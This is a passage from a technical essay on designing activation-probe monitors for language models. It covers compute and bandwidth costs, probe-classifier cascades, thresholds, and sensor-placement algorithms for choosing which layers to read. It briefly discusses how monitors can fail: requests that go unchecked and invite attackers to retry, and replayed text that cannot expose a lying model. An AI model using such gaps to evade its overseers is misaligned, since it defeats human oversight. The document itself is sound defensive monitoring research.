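*Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) found that a truth probe's direction at layer 25 captured 1.01% of the variance on one task and 0.67% on another. The largest direction perpendicular to it captured 33% and 36%. The truth direction's shares are small, but they are well above the average of 0.024% per direction in an activation with 4,096 entries. A truth direction like this would probably be lost if a developer kept two components, but it might survive if they kept several hundred. The conflict with classical placement therefore depends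 on how many components the developer keeps.

PCA has performed poorly at detecting concepts. Barez and colleagues cite a benchmark in which it did worse than most baselines. *Investigating Task-Specific Prompts and Sparse Autoencoders for Activation Monitoring* (Tillman and Mossing, 2025) tested a method that takes the first principal component of the differences between pairs of activations. The method did no better than asking the model whether the text had the target property, and using only pairs with different labels barely helped. A developer who needs to compress activations can avoid this problem by using labels to choose the directions, for example by keeping each site's probe score instead of its top principal components.

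### Sparse autoencoder features

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that rewrites each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary:

$$z = \text{TopK}(W_e h + b_e), \qquad h \approx W_d z + b_d$$

TopK keeps the $k$ largest values and sets the rest to zero. Training adjusts the matrices and constants so that the sum comes close to the original activation. The entries of $z$ are called features, and researchers hope each one corresponds to a single recognisable idea, such as threats or chemical names. A monitor can apply a linear probe to $z$ instead of $h$.

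An SAE is trained without labels to reconstruct its input accurately, so it can lose faint signals for the same reason as PCA. In Carmichael's experiment, a probe on 24,576 SAE features had a correlation of 0.255 with loss after controlling for confidence, compared with 0.288 for a probe on the 768 raw entries.

Tillman and Mossing at OpenAI got better results with a version of GPT-4o. Their SAE had about 512,000 features, with 64 active at each token. They took each feature's highest value over the whole text, kept the 1,000 features whose average highest value differed most between the classes, and trained a logistic regression on them. They used this method to classify harassment, violence, wrong answers to factual questions and the sentiment of film reviews.

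With enough training data, these SAE probes beat probes on the raw activation at the last token. For harassment, probes using as few as ten features were competitive with plentiful data. The exception was sentiment with little data, where the SAE probes did worse. Tillman and Mossing suspect that the last token holds most of the information about sentiment and that the other tokens mainly add noise.

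Taking the maximum over tokens was crucial for the SAE probes, but it made probes on raw activations worse. This makes sense if each SAE feature responds to one kind of content, because its maximum then shows whether that content appeared anywhere in the text. A single raw activation mixes many kinds of content, so its maximum may be unrelated to the target. The main comparison therefore gives the SAE probe the whole text but the raw probe only the last token. A raw probe that learned how much weight to give each token would be a fairer baseline.

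The SAE probes also generalised unevenly. Tillman and Mossing trained probes for harassment and for violence on English text and tested them on other languages. They also trained probes for both on single messages and tested them on conversations. In two of these four cases, SAE probes did worse on the new kind of text than raw probes that had scored the same on familiar text. The drop was clearest on other languages. A developer who already has an SAE can reasonably add its features to the candidates, but should compare them with raw activations on text unlike the training data before training another.

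## Counting what a monitor costs

The budget in the placement problem has to cover the probe's arithmetic, moving and storing activations, labelled data and training, delay, and handling false alarms. Monitoring another layer increases some of these a lot and others hardly at all.

### Arithmetic

Take a model with 46 layers and 4,096 entries per activation, the example Cunningham and colleagues use. A linear probe takes two operations per entry, a multiplication and an addition. If it reads one activation at every layer, it needs

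$$2 \times 46 \times 4{,}096 = 376{,}832$$

operations per token, or about 377,000. The usual alternative is a separate language model that reads the conversation as text. A model with $N$ parameters needs roughly $2N$ operations per token, so a monitor with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion. That is about 21,000 times as much as the probe on all layers.

More elaborate probes take more compute. The table's small neural network has two hidden layers of 100 units, the size Kramár and colleagues use. Its sparse autoencoder has 512,000 features, about as many as Tillman and Mossing's.

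| What runs | Operations per token | Share of the separate monitor's |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, one layer | 8,192 | 0.0001% |
| Linear probe, 46 layers | 377,000 | 0.005% |
| Small neural network, one layer | 839,000 | 0.01% |
| Small neural network, 46 layers | 37.7 million | 0.5% |
| Sparse autoencoder, one layer | 4.2 billion | 52% |
| Separate 4-billion-parameter monitor | 8 billion | 100% |

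Only the sparse autoencoder takes a lot of compute. It has to calculate all 512,000 features to find the few with the largest values, so adding one at a second layer takes as much compute as a separate monitor would.

Guan, Chen and Pan (2026), in *When Do Model Internals Help?*, compared probes on one layer of Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct with Qwen3Guard, a safety classifier with 4 billion parameters. For an average conversation of about 440 tokens, they estimate 4.5 million operations for a probe that scores every token and 3.4 trillion for Qwen3Guard, about 760,000 times as many. This ratio is much higher than 21,000 mainly because the probe reads one layer instead of 46. Qwen3Guard was the better detector, with an AUROC of 0.996, compared with 0.971 for this probe and 0.982 for the best probe.

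### Moving activations

These counts assume that the probe runs where the activations are. Language models run on graphics processors (GPUs) with their own fast memory. Running a monitor on the host computer's ordinary processor requires copying the activations over a slower link.

Yu, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Enabling Performant and Flexible Model-Internal Observability for LLM Inference*, measured this overhead and built a system, DMI-Lib, to reduce it. DMI-Lib copies each activation into a buffer in GPU memory and sends the buffer's contents to the host while the GPU keeps computing. They tested it on three models with 4 to 14 billion parameters. With one reading point per layer and two more at the end of the model, DMI-Lib slowed batch processing by 1.0% to 3.3%. With seven reading points per layer, the slowdown was 0.4% to 6.8%. When the system served requests as they arrived,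 at moderate load, the average overhead was about 6%.

The standard method is much slower. Most researchers build their models in PyTorch, a software library that lets them attach a Python function called a hook to any module. Hooks at the same seven reading points per layer slowed processing by 34% to 60%.

A monitor can slow a model by interrupting its computation as well as by copying data. Serving systems run a prepared sequence of GPU operations, and a Python function in the middle breaks it up. When Yu and colleagues removed the GPU buffer from DMI-Lib and fell back on Python functions, generating a token took 64% longer, and slower computation accounted for 95% of the increase. Even if only its score leaves the GPU, a probe that runs there could cause the same slowdown if a developer attaches it as a Python function instead of making it part of the prepared sequence.

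The link also has a hard bandwidth limit. A PCIe 5 link, common in current servers, can carry roughly 64 GB per second in each direction. If a server reads prompts at 100,000 tokens per second, one site per layer in the example model produces about 38 GB of activations per second, which fits, but four sites per layer produce 151 GB per second, which exceeds the link's capacity. A single site at one layer produces only 0.8 GB per second.

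When Yu and colleagues went beyond the limit by switching on all 325 reading points during prompt processing, DMI-Lib's overhead rose to between 575% and 726%. Most monitors would face a less demanding test, because these reading points included attention weights, whose number grows with the square of the text's length. Switching off some of the reading points kept the overhead between 0.4% and 16.9%. DMI-Lib can also skip some requests, which reduced the overhead from 692% to 56% in one test. Skipping requests may be fine for research, but in a safety monitor it gives an attacker a reason to keep trying, because some requests go unchecked.

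Some sites are also harder to reach than others. On a small Qwen3 model, reading the attention or MLP output left the model's results exactly the same. Reading the queries and keys, the vectors from which attention computes its weights, changed the results slightly at the usual 16-bit precision. The attention weights were unavailable because fast attention software never writes them to memory.

A linear probe can avoid the link almost completely. Its weighted sum over the joined activations splits into one term per layer:

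$$w \cdot h = \sum_{l=1}^{46} w_l \cdot h_l$$

The GPU can compute the probe's term for each layer when that layer finishes, add it to a running total and discard the activation. If the model is spread over several GPUs, each one passes on its subtotal. One number per token leaves the GPU, however many layers the probe reads.

### Storing activations

Most models store each entry in 2 bytes, so saving every layer of the example model takes about 377 KB per token, or 377 GB per million tokens. For a million tokens, saving one layer takes 8.2 GB, and saving just the finished scores takes 2 MB. Saving each layer's term in the sum as well would take about another 92 MB and would let a developer see later which layers caused an alarm.

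A deployed monitor therefore has little reason to store activations, but a developer training probes uses the same activations many times. Cunningham and colleagues recommend recomputing activations during training, because loading saved ones took far longer than running the model again. They also train several probes at once on each new batch of activations. Kramár and colleagues instead recommend saving activations to disk, which lets them try new probe designs quickly and on much smaller machines than Gemini needs.

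Kramár and colleagues attribute the difference to the number of layers, since they train on one layer and Cunningham and colleagues train on many. A rough calculation supports this. If the example model has 27 billion parameters and runs on hardware that sustains 400 trillion operations per second, it needs about 135 seconds to process a million tokens. Loading the saved activations at 2 GB per second takes about 190 seconds for all layers, but only 4 seconds for one. Faster disks would favor saving, but at a given disk speed a developer can usually save activations from a handful of layers and may do better to recompute them when reading every layer.

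### Replaying text through another model

Probes need little extra compute only because the monitored model has already computed the activations. If those activations aren't available, a developer can run the conversation through a second model and probe that one instead. This might be necessary when the monitored model belongs to another company, or convenient when a good probe already exists for a different model.

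Guan and colleagues monitored conversations from two smaller models by replaying the text through Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct and applying their probes for that model. Replay requires a full pass through the 32-billion-parameter model, or about 64 billion operations per token. That is eight times as many as a 4-billion-parameter text monitor needs, and about 21 times as many as the smaller monitored model, which has 1.5 billion parameters, needs to process the same token.

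The probes also became less accurate. The table gives their AUROC on complete responses.

| Monitor | Qwen2.5-32B, own activations | Qwen2.5-1.5B, replayed | Qwen3-4B, replayed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe on the average activation | 0.982 | 0.844 | 0.784 |
| Probe with a moving average of token scores | 0.971 | 0.962 | 0.887 |
| Fine-tuned text monitor | 0.995 | 0.968 | 0.955 |
| Qwen3Guard | 0.996 | 0.978 | 0.916 |

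The text monitors also lost accuracy, so these conversations were probably harder to judge. But both beat every probe on the replayed conversations and cost much less.

Replay also removes the main advantage of reading activations. The second model's activations depend only on the text it receives, so they can't reveal anything about the monitored model that isn't in that text. If a lying model and an honest one produce the same denial, the replayed activations are identical.

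Replaying the text through the same model avoids this problem, as long as the text includes any hidden prompt and reasoning. This lets an operator investigate a suspicious conversation weeks later, having stored only the text.

### Labelled data and training

Kramár and colleagues trained on only 3,175 examples, including 1,928 short attack prompts that security experts had selected and labelled. Guan and colleagues used 20,000 labelled responses from a public dataset. Cunningham and colleagues used synthetic conversations labelled by a classifier based on a language model. Training on more than a quarter of their dataset didn't improve the probe.

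A probe that reads more layers has more weights to fit with the same data. In the example model, a linear probe has 4,096 weights if it reads one layer and 188,416 if it reads all 46. With 3,175 examples, that is 1.3 and 59 weights per example. A probe that reads every layer therefore needs a stronger weight penalty or more data to avoid fitting chance correlations. The many tokens in a conversation are not independent examples, because they share a topic, a writer and usually a label.

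Kramár and colleagues found that including prompts of up to a million tokens made training a probe 22 times as expensive, because the activations no longer fit in the accelerators' memory. In the example model, the activations for a million-token prompt take up 8.2 GB at a single layer and 377 GB across all layers. They avoided most of this expense by changing how the probe combines tokens. Their best probe trained without long prompts had a weighted test error of 2.50%, compared with 2.38% for one trained with them.

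### Delay

A probe on the GPU adds almost no delay. Even copying every layer's activations to the host adds little. For Llama-3.1-8B, Yu and colleagues measured 7.3 milliseconds per generated token with DMI-Lib and 7.0 without it. A score from the last layer arrives only about 3.5 milliseconds later than one from a middle layer.

How the operator acts on the score matters far more. In Guan and colleagues' blocking experiments, the monitor scores the complete response before the user sees any of it. Responses in one of Yu and colleagues' datasets average 549 tokens. At 7 milliseconds per token, a response of that length takes 3.8 seconds to generate, and the user would wait that long for the first word. A monitor that scores each token as it appears avoids the wait, but the user may read part of a harmful answer before the monitor flags it.

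### False alarms

An alarm can lead to a refusal, a human review or a check by a slower classifier, and each of these has drawbacks. To set the threshold, Kramár and colleagues count false alarms on ordinary prompts ten times as heavily as missed attacks, and 25 times as heavily as false alarms on harmless security questions. An earlier version counted ordinary false alarms fifty times as heavily as missed attacks. For their chosen probe design, that version flagged 0.2% of ordinary short prompts instead of 0.7%, but it missed 16.7% of short attacks instead of 8.6%. With a million harmless requests a day, it would raise about 5,000 fewer false alarms daily.

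Choosing a threshold also takes a lot of harmless data. Guan and colleagues chose thresholds for a 5% false positive rate, but on the test data their probes flagged between 10% and 19% of safe responses, while the two text monitors flagged about 6%. They had only 51 safe responses for setting the threshold, so each one counted for about two percentage points. To aim for a 0.1% rate, a developer would need at least 10,000 harmless conversations to have ten of them above the threshold. This requirement is the same whether the monitor reads one layer or 46.

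### Cascades

A cascade makes false alarms cheaper. The probe scores every request, and only the doubtful ones go to a slower and more accurate classifier. If the probe costs $c_1$ per request, the second classifier costs $c_2$, and the probe passes on a share $q$ of requests, the average cost is

$$c = c_1 + q\,c_2$$

A probe uses almost no compute ($c_1 \approx 0$), so the two stages together use roughly $q$ times the compute of running the second classifier on every input, where $q$ is the fraction of inputs the probe flags. The probe's threshold can be low, because a false alarm at this stage leads to a second check instead of a refusal.

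Cunningham and colleagues ran such a system on real Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic in December 2025, in a shadow deployment, which scores requests without acting on the result. The probe passed 5.5% of traffic to a classifier fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model. The final score combined the probe's score, weighted 0.55, with the classifier's, weighted 0.45. The system would have refused 0.05% of requests.

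The whole system used about 40 times less compute than Anthropic's exchange classifier, an earlier language-model monitor that reads each response together with its prompt. A newer and better-optimised second-stage classifier accounts for a factor of about 3, which leaves a factor of about 14 for the probe. The formula predicts a factor of 18 for $q = 0.055$, which is fairly close.

Anthropic's previous cascade shows why the first stage needs to use so little compute. Its first stage was a small language model instead of a probe, and it used about a third as much compute per input as the second stage. Only about 10% of traffic went on to the second stage, but the small model ran on all traffic and accounted for 77% of the total compute. The version with the probe used about an eighth as much compute as the previous cascade.

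The evidence on safety is weaker. People paid to break the new system found one serious weakness in about 198,000 attempts, compared with two in 226,000 for the exchange classifier. These counts are too small to show which is safer. The new system refused 0.050% of production traffic and the exchange classifier refused 0.038%, though the two figures come from different periods.

Kramár and colleagues set two thresholds on a probe's score. Requests that score below the lower one pass, those above the upper one count as attacks, and those in between go to Gemini 2.5 Flash, which is prompted to classify them. To choose the thresholds, they start by sending every request to Flash. They then move requests from both ends of the score range to the probe, always where this adds the least error per Flash call avoided.

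This cascade had a lower weighted error than Flash alone at about one fiftieth of the cost, which means sending about 2% of requests to Flash if all requests cost the same. The setting with the lowest error sent more, but the paper gives the share as 8% in one place and about 3% in another. Sending more than that raised the error, because the probe was right about some cases that Flash got wrong. The confidence intervals overlap at most settings, so the reduction in error is uncertain, but the saving is clear. These figures come from test datasets, and the saving would differ on live traffic with a different mix of requests.

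A cascade misses any attack that the probe scores as harmless. If the probe sends 95% of attacks to the second classifier, and that classifier catches 90% of those, the system catches 85.5% of all attacks. The best reading sites for a cascade therefore give the probe very high recall at a false positive rate of around 5%. These may differ from the best sites for a probe that refuses requests by itself.

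### How many layers to read

Reading 46 layers instead of one with a linear probe that runs in place adds about 369,000 operations per token. A model with 27 billion parameters already performs about 54 billion operations per token, so the increase is less than 0.001%, which is too small to be a reason to read fewer layers.

Other constraints are better reasons to limit the number of sites a monitor reads. If activations have to leave the GPU, reading too many sites can overload the link. Training on all layers means loading 46 times as much data or running the model again for every experiment. A developer with a few thousand labelled examples may not be able to fit 188,416 weights reliably, and a probe that overfits will raise more false alarms on new traffic. Engineers also have to build support for each kind of reading site into the serving system and check that it still works when the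 model or the software changes.

A small set of layers is therefore most useful while a monitor is being developed, or when the serving system can't run the probe in place. A developer could compute all 46 layers once on a sample of the data, choose four, and save only those for the full dataset. The saved activations would take up 33 GB per million tokens instead of 377 GB, and there would be 16,384 weights to fit.

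## Choosing a set of layers with sensor placement algorithms

A developer may want to save activations from only four of a model's 36 layers. The four with the best individual probes may be a poor choice, because neighbouring layers are so similar. Sensor placement algorithms instead use a criterion $F(S)$ to score whole sets of sites, and search for a set $S$ with a high score.

### Exhaustive search

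The simplest search computes $F$ for every set of the right size and keeps the best one. With one site per layer, a 36-layer model has 58,905 sets of four. If every set needs its own probe and training takes one second, the search takes about 16 hours. If a formula gives $F$ instead, a search at 100,000 sets per second takes less than a second.

The number of possible sets grows quickly with the number of candidates and the set size. With four sites per layer, trying every set of four sites takes about three minutes at the same speed, but trying every set of eight takes more than a year.

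Most engineering problems are far larger than this. *On Submodularity and Controllability in Complex Dynamical Networks* (Summers, Cortesi and Lygeros, 2014) considers where to build ten power links in a simplified model of the European grid, with 2,701 possible locations and about $5.6 \times 10^{27}$ ways to choose ten. The classical methods exist because nobody can search that many sets, but a developer choosing a few layers can often search every possible set.

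### Convex relaxation

Choosing sensors is hard because each one is either in the set or out of it. Convex relaxation allows fractions. Each candidate $i$ gets a weight $\beta_i$ between 0 and 1, and the weights must add up to $p$, the number of sensors allowed. In the version that Manohar and colleagues describe, the problem becomes

$$\max_{\beta} \; \log\det \sum_{i=1}^{n} \beta_i\,\theta_i^\top\theta_i \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_{i=1}^{n} \beta_i = p, \quad 0 \le \beta_i \le 1$$

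The row vector $\theta_i$ describes how sensor $i$ responds to the unknown quantities, and the log determinant measures how precisely the sensors together determine those quantities. Any local maximum of this problem is also a global maximum, so standard software finds the optimum. The developer then keeps the $p$ sensors with the largest weights.

The relaxed optimum is also an upper bound on the score of any real set, because every real set is one of the allowed choices of weights. If the relaxed optimum is 10.0 and the rounded set scores 9.6, the rounded set is at most 4% below the best set. Joshi and Boyd (2009), in *Sensor Selection via Convex Optimization*, get both a set and a bound this way, but they do not guarantee that the gap between them is small. If the rounded set scores 6.0, the developer can't tell whether the set is poor or the bound is loose.

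Rounding can be unreliable when some candidate layers are near-copies of each other. If layers 21, 22 and 23 hold almost the same information, the relaxation may give each a weight of one third. Rounding can then drop all three, even though the best set includes one of them.

### QR factorisation with column pivoting

QR pivoting works on a table with one column per candidate site. In Manohar and colleagues' method, the rows are the leading patterns in the training data, and each column lists how strongly those patterns appear at one site. The algorithm repeats two steps until it has enough sensors:

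1. Choose the longest remaining column.
2. From every other column, subtract the part that points in the same direction as the chosen one.

Suppose there are two patterns and four sites:

| | Site 1 | Site 2 | Site 3 | Site 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pattern 1 | 6 | 5 | 2 | 1 |
| Pattern 2 | 0 | −1 | 2 | 1 |

The algorithm chooses site 1 first because its column is the longest, with length 6. Subtracting that column's direction removes the first row from the other columns and leaves −1, 2 and 1. Site 3 now has the longest column, so the algorithm chooses it second. Site 2's column was much longer than site 3's at the start, but it mostly repeats site 1's.

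The two columns had lengths 6 and 2 when the algorithm chose them, and the product, 12, is the absolute value of their determinant. Sites 1 and 2 would have given 6 instead of 12. The algorithm is a quick, approximate way to make the determinant large, which limits how much noise in the readings distorts the reconstruction.

QR pivoting is fast, and software for it is widely available. In one of Manohar and colleagues' examples, a simulated fluid flowing past a cylinder, it chose 42 sensors from about 90,000 grid points. Their readings reconstructed the flow almost as well as the 42 leading patterns allow. Williams, Zahn and Kutz (2022), in *Data-driven sensor placement with shallow decoder networks*, compared QR pivoting with a method that trains a neural network on all positions and gradually removes the inputs with the smallest weights. QR pivoting chose better positions, even when a neural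 network did the reconstruction.

QR pivoting is a poor choice for monitors because it never uses the labels. Suppose each column holds one layer's probe scores on a set of prompts, rescaled to the same variance. A layer whose probe outputs pure noise is the hardest to predict from the others, so QR pivoting would choose it early. When applied to raw activations, it favours high-variance directions and can miss the target altogether.

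### Greedy selection and its guarantee

Greedy selection works with any criterion. It starts with an empty set, computes how much each candidate would raise $F$, and adds the candidate with the largest gain. It repeats this with the remaining candidates and never removes one it has chosen. Choosing four layers out of 36 takes $36 + 35 + 34 + 33 = 138$ evaluations, instead of the 58,905 needed to try every set of four.

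The result is provably close to the best set if $F$ meets three conditions:

- The empty set scores zero.
- Adding a sensor never lowers the score.
- $F$ is submodular, which means that a sensor adds no more to a larger set than to a smaller one inside it.

In symbols, submodularity requires that for every $S \subseteq T$ and every sensor $v$ outside $T$,

$$F(S \cup \{v\}) - F(S) \ge F(T \cup \{v\}) - F(T)$$

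The proof is short. Suppose the best set of $k$ sensors scores $F^*$ and the current set falls short of it by a gap $g$. Adding all $k$ of the best sensors to the current set would close the gap, because extra sensors never hurt. Diminishing returns imply that the gains from adding each of them separately sum to at least $g$, so at least one of them gains $g/k$ or more. The greedy step does at least as well, which means that every step shrinks the gap to at most $1 - 1/k$ of its previous size. After $k$ steps,

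$$F(S_{\text{greedy}}) \ge \left(1 - \left(1 - \tfrac{1}{k}\right)^k\right) F^* \ge \left(1 - \tfrac{1}{e}\right) F^*$$

The guarantee is 68% of the optimum for four sensors and falls towards 63% for large sets.

Krause and colleagues used this result to place temperature sensors. Earlier work had often chosen positions with the highest entropy, where the readings are hardest to predict from one another. That rule pushes sensors to the walls, where part of the area they cover lies outside the room. Krause and colleagues instead maximised the mutual information between the chosen positions and all the others, and proved that greedy selection achieves at least $1 - 1/e$ of the optimal value. Submodularity also reduces computation, because a sensor's gain can only shrink as the set grows. The algorithm can therefore skip any candidate whose gain in an earlier round was below the current best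 candidate's.

Greedy selection usually does much better than the guaranteed 63% of the optimum. Summers and colleagues used it to choose 7 of 25 positions in a randomly generated system and compared the result with all 480,700 possible sets. The greedy set reached about 99% of the optimum and beat 99.93% of the alternatives. The guarantee was uninformative in this case because every possible set scored above 63% of the optimum.

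### Which Gramian measures qualify

The observability Gramian $Q$ is a matrix, so a placement algorithm has to reduce it to one number. The Gramian of a set of sensors is the sum of the sensors' individual Gramians, which makes some choices of that number easy to analyse. Summers and colleagues studied actuators, the devices that push a system, but note that their results have direct counterparts for sensors.

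| Measure of $Q$ | Diminishing returns? | Result of greedy selection |
|---|---|---|
| Trace | Gains are constant | Exactly the best set |
| Log determinant | Yes | Guarantee applies if $Q$ is always invertible |
| Rank | Yes | Guarantee applies |
| Minus the trace of $Q^{-1}$ | Not always | No guarantee |
| Smallest eigenvalue | Not always | No guarantee |

The trace is the easiest to maximise but does not account for redundancy. In a static system with two state variables, two sensors on the first variable give $Q = \text{diag}(2, 0)$, and one sensor on each gives $Q = \text{diag}(1, 1)$. Both have a trace of 2, but the first pair gives no information about the second variable. The determinant is 0 for the first pair and 1 for the second.

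Minus the trace of $Q^{-1}$, one of the measures in this table, is not submodular, although Summers and colleagues published a proof that it was. Olshevsky (2016), in *On (Non)Supermodularity of Average Control Energy*, found the error and built a counterexample with two state variables. In it, adding the same two actuators lowers the trace of the inverse by about 0.003449 times a constant for the smaller starting set and 0.003509 times that constant for the larger one. The proof had assumed that if one matrix is at least as large as another, its square is too, which is true of positive numbers but can fail for matrices. The violation in the counterexample is under 2%, so greedy selection may still work well with this measure, but the guarantee doesn't cover it.

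All five measures score sensors by how well they reveal the whole state. A monitor only has to estimate its target, so choosing its sensors requires a different criterion.

### A criterion for detection

Suppose each site in $S$ produces one score, and the scores follow a Gaussian distribution for harmless prompts and for unsafe ones. Let the two distributions have the same covariance $\Sigma$, and let $\Delta$ be the difference between their means. A natural measure of how well the set separates them is

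$$d^2 = \Delta^\top \Sigma^{-1} \Delta$$

This is the largest value of the ratio that linear discriminant analysis maximises, and the best weights are $w = \Sigma^{-1}\Delta$. With these weights, the combined score has a variance of $d^2$ within each class and a gap of $d^2$ between the class means. The difference between a random unsafe score and a random harmless one is therefore Gaussian with mean $d^2$ and variance $2d^2$. The AUROC is the probability that this difference is positive:

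$$\text{AUROC} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{d}{\sqrt{2}}\right)$$

Here $\Phi(x)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable is below $x$. Recall at a 1% false positive rate is $\Phi(d - 2.33)$. Both increase with $d$, so under these assumptions ranking sets by either one gives the same order.

*Near-Optimal Sparse Sensing for Gaussian Detection with Correlated Observations* (Coutino, Chepuri and Leus, 2017) studies how to choose sensors by this criterion, which it calls the signal-to-noise ratio. It shows that two common measures of the distance between distributions, the Kullback–Leibler divergence and the Bhattacharyya distance, reduce to constant multiples of this ratio.

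If the errors of different sensors are uncorrelated, $\Sigma$ is diagonal and

$$d^2 = \sum_{i \in S} \frac{\Delta_i^2}{\sigma_i^2}$$

where $\sigma_i^2$ is the variance of sensor $i$. Each sensor then contributes a fixed amount, and choosing the best individual sensors gives the best set. Much of the theory relies on a similar assumption. Chepuri and Leus (2015), in *Sparsity-Promoting Sensor Selection for Non-Linear Measurement Models*, for example, allow complicated sensors but require independent observations. Layers of one network are nowhere near independent.

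### An example with four layers

Suppose the probe scores at three layers each have a variance of 1. The separation between unsafe and harmless prompts is 2.0 at layer A, 1.9 at B and 1.2 at C. The errors at A and B have a correlation of 0.95, as might happen with neighbouring layers, and the errors at C have a correlation of 0.1 with those at each of the other two. A fourth layer, D, has a separation of 0, and its errors have a correlation of 0.8 with those at A.

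| Layers read | $d^2$ | AUROC | Recall at 1% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4.00 | 0.921 | 37% |
| B | 3.61 | 0.910 | 33% |
| C | 1.44 | 0.802 | 13% |
| D | 0.00 | 0.500 | 1% |
| A and B | 4.00 | 0.921 | 37% |
| B and C | 4.64 | 0.936 | 43% |
| A and C | 5.01 | 0.943 | 46% |
| A and D | 11.11 | 0.991 | 84% |

The two best single layers, A and B, make the worst pair in the table. Adding B to A does not improve the AUROC, while adding the much weaker layer C raises it from 0.921 to 0.943.

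The gain from adding one layer $j$ to a set $S$ explains these results:

$$\text{gain} = \frac{(\Delta_j - \hat{\Delta}_j)^2}{v_j}$$

Here $\hat{\Delta}_j$ is the separation at layer $j$ predicted linearly from the layers in $S$, and $v_j$ is the variance of $j$ that this prediction leaves unexplained. Given A, the predicted separation at B is $0.95 \times 2.0 = 1.9$. The actual separation at B is also 1.9, so the gain is zero. At C the predicted separation is 0.2 and the actual one is 1.2, so the gain is $1.0^2/0.99 = 1.01$.

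At D the expected separation is 1.6 and the actual one is 0, so the gain is $1.6^2/0.36 = 7.11$. Layer D has no information about the target, but it shares much of A's noise. The best monitor subtracts 0.8 times D's score from A's, which keeps the separation at 2.0 and reduces the standard deviation from 1 to 0.6. In a language model, D could be an early layer that represents the topic of a prompt. If chemistry prompts raise the score at A whether or not they are harmful, subtracting the topic signal makes the harmful ones easier to detect.

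A layer sweep would rank D last. Rules that penalise redundancy would also reject it, because D is strongly correlated with A and adds no signal of its own.

### When greedy selection fails

Layer D violates diminishing returns. Adding it to the empty set leaves $d^2$ unchanged, but adding it to the set {A} increases $d^2$ by 7.11, so $d^2$ isn't submodular and the 63% guarantee doesn't apply. Greedy selection still finds the best pair in this example because it picks A first, and D then gives the largest gain.

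Greedy selection does badly if the useful layers are all weak on their own. Coutino and colleagues give an example with three sensors. Sensor 3 has $d^2 = 1$. Sensors 1 and 2 are so noisy that each has $d^2 = 1 - \rho^2$, but their noise has a correlation of $-\rho$ and mostly cancels when a detector adds them together. With $\rho = 0.9$, each has $d^2 = 0.19$, while the pair has $d^2 = 3.8$. Greedy selection picks sensor 3 first, so the pair it ends up with has a $d^2$ of only 1.19. That pair's AUROC is 0.780, compared with 0.916 for the best pair. As $\rho$ approaches 1, the greedy pair's $d^2$ falls to a quarter of the optimum.

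A weaker guarantee covers criteria that are nearly submodular. If the condition fails by at most $\varepsilon$, then for $k$ sensors

$$F(S_{\text{greedy}}) \ge \left(1 - \tfrac{1}{e}\right)F^* - k\varepsilon$$

Coutino and colleagues bound $\varepsilon$ for $d^2$ using the condition number of $\Sigma$, the ratio of its largest eigenvalue to its smallest. The bound is useful when the errors are nearly uncorrelated. For A and D, $\varepsilon$ is at least 7.11, and the formula shows only that $d^2$ is above about −7, which is always true. Even the full guarantee would be weak here. If the best set has $d^2 = 5$ and an AUROC of 0.943, a set with 63% of that $d^2$ meets the guarantee but has an AUROC of 0.896.

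They also propose a submodular substitute, which multiplies $d^2$ by a second factor chosen so that the logarithm of the product has diminishing returns. In the three-sensor example, this criterion gives all three sensors the same score at first. Breaking ties at random then yields 75% of the best $d^2$ on average as $\rho$ approaches 1, instead of 25%.

In most of their simulations, however, plain greedy selection on $d^2$ did better. It outperformed both the substitute and the convex relaxation in 1,000 random problems with 15 sensors, and again with 50 sensors. The substitute did better in a problem with 200 sensors, half of which had correlated errors. It reached the maximum with half of the sensors, while plain greedy selection needed all of them. Both criteria use the same matrix calculations, so a developer can run both searches and keep the better set.

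Noise cancellation also depends on a correlation that may not hold in deployment. Suppose a developer trains the monitor on A and D, and the correlation between the two layers is 0.4 on new traffic instead of 0.8. Subtracting D now adds as much noise as it removes, and the AUROC is 0.921, the same as for A alone. If the correlation disappears, the AUROC drops to 0.865, and a threshold set for 1% false positives flags about 14% of harmless prompts. A layer that helps only by cancelling noise therefore needs testing on several kinds of text.

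### How much correlated layers can add

Correlation also limits how much a monitor gains from reading more layers. Suppose $n$ layers all have the same separation $\delta$, a variance of 1 and the same correlation $\rho$ with each other. Then

$$d^2 = \frac{n\,\delta^2}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

With uncorrelated errors, $d^2$ grows without limit. With any positive correlation, it can't exceed $\delta^2/\rho$. The table gives the AUROC for $\delta = 1.5$.

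| Correlation | 1 layer | 4 layers | 36 layers | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.856 | 0.983 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| 0.5 | 0.856 | 0.910 | 0.931 | 0.933 |
| 0.9 | 0.856 | 0.865 | 0.868 | 0.868 |

At a correlation of 0.9, four layers provide most of the possible benefit, and that benefit is small. In real networks, the correlation varies between pairs of layers. Distant layers probably share fewer errors, which is the reason to choose a set carefully instead of taking neighbouring layers.

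Language models used as classifiers have the same problem. In *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model*, Turkmen, Buyukates and Bastopcu (2026) chose small groups of models from a pool of 12 to judge whether answers to medical questions were correct. They prove that choosing the most accurate models is optimal if the errors are independent. They also prove that if the models are equally accurate and every pair has the same positive correlation, adding more models cannot push the error rate below a certain floor. By their formula, that floor is about 13% for models that are each 80% accurate and have a correlation of 0.55.

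The measured correlation between the 12 models averaged 0.55. It was around 0.7 to 0.8 for models from the same family and 0.4 to 0.5 across families. The researchers' greedy method added the model that provided the most information about the correct label, given the models already in the group. Its group of five had an error rate of 16.3%, compared with 17.0% for the five most accurate models. Two of the models in the greedy group came from OpenAI, compared with four of the five most accurate.

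A simpler rule, which rewards accuracy and penalises similarity, did worse than either. It chose a model with 66% accuracy second because its answers differed from those of the first, and its error rate levelled off at around 17.3%. Turkmen and colleagues trace the problem to a missing term. For a model $j$ and a group $S$, and if errors are equally likely for either label, the new information is

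$$I(Y; X_j) - I(X_j; X_S) + I(E_j; E_S)$$

where $Y$ is the correct label, $X$ stands for the answers and $E$ for the errors. The simpler rule uses only the first two terms. The third is positive because shared errors can help a decoder work out when the group is wrong, much as layer D helps the monitor to correct layer A.

The improvement of 0.7 percentage points is modest. On film reviews, where the correlation averaged 0.90, the improvement was even smaller. A model's layers pass along the same residual stream, so they may well resemble the film review case more than the medical one.

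### Applying the criterion to layers

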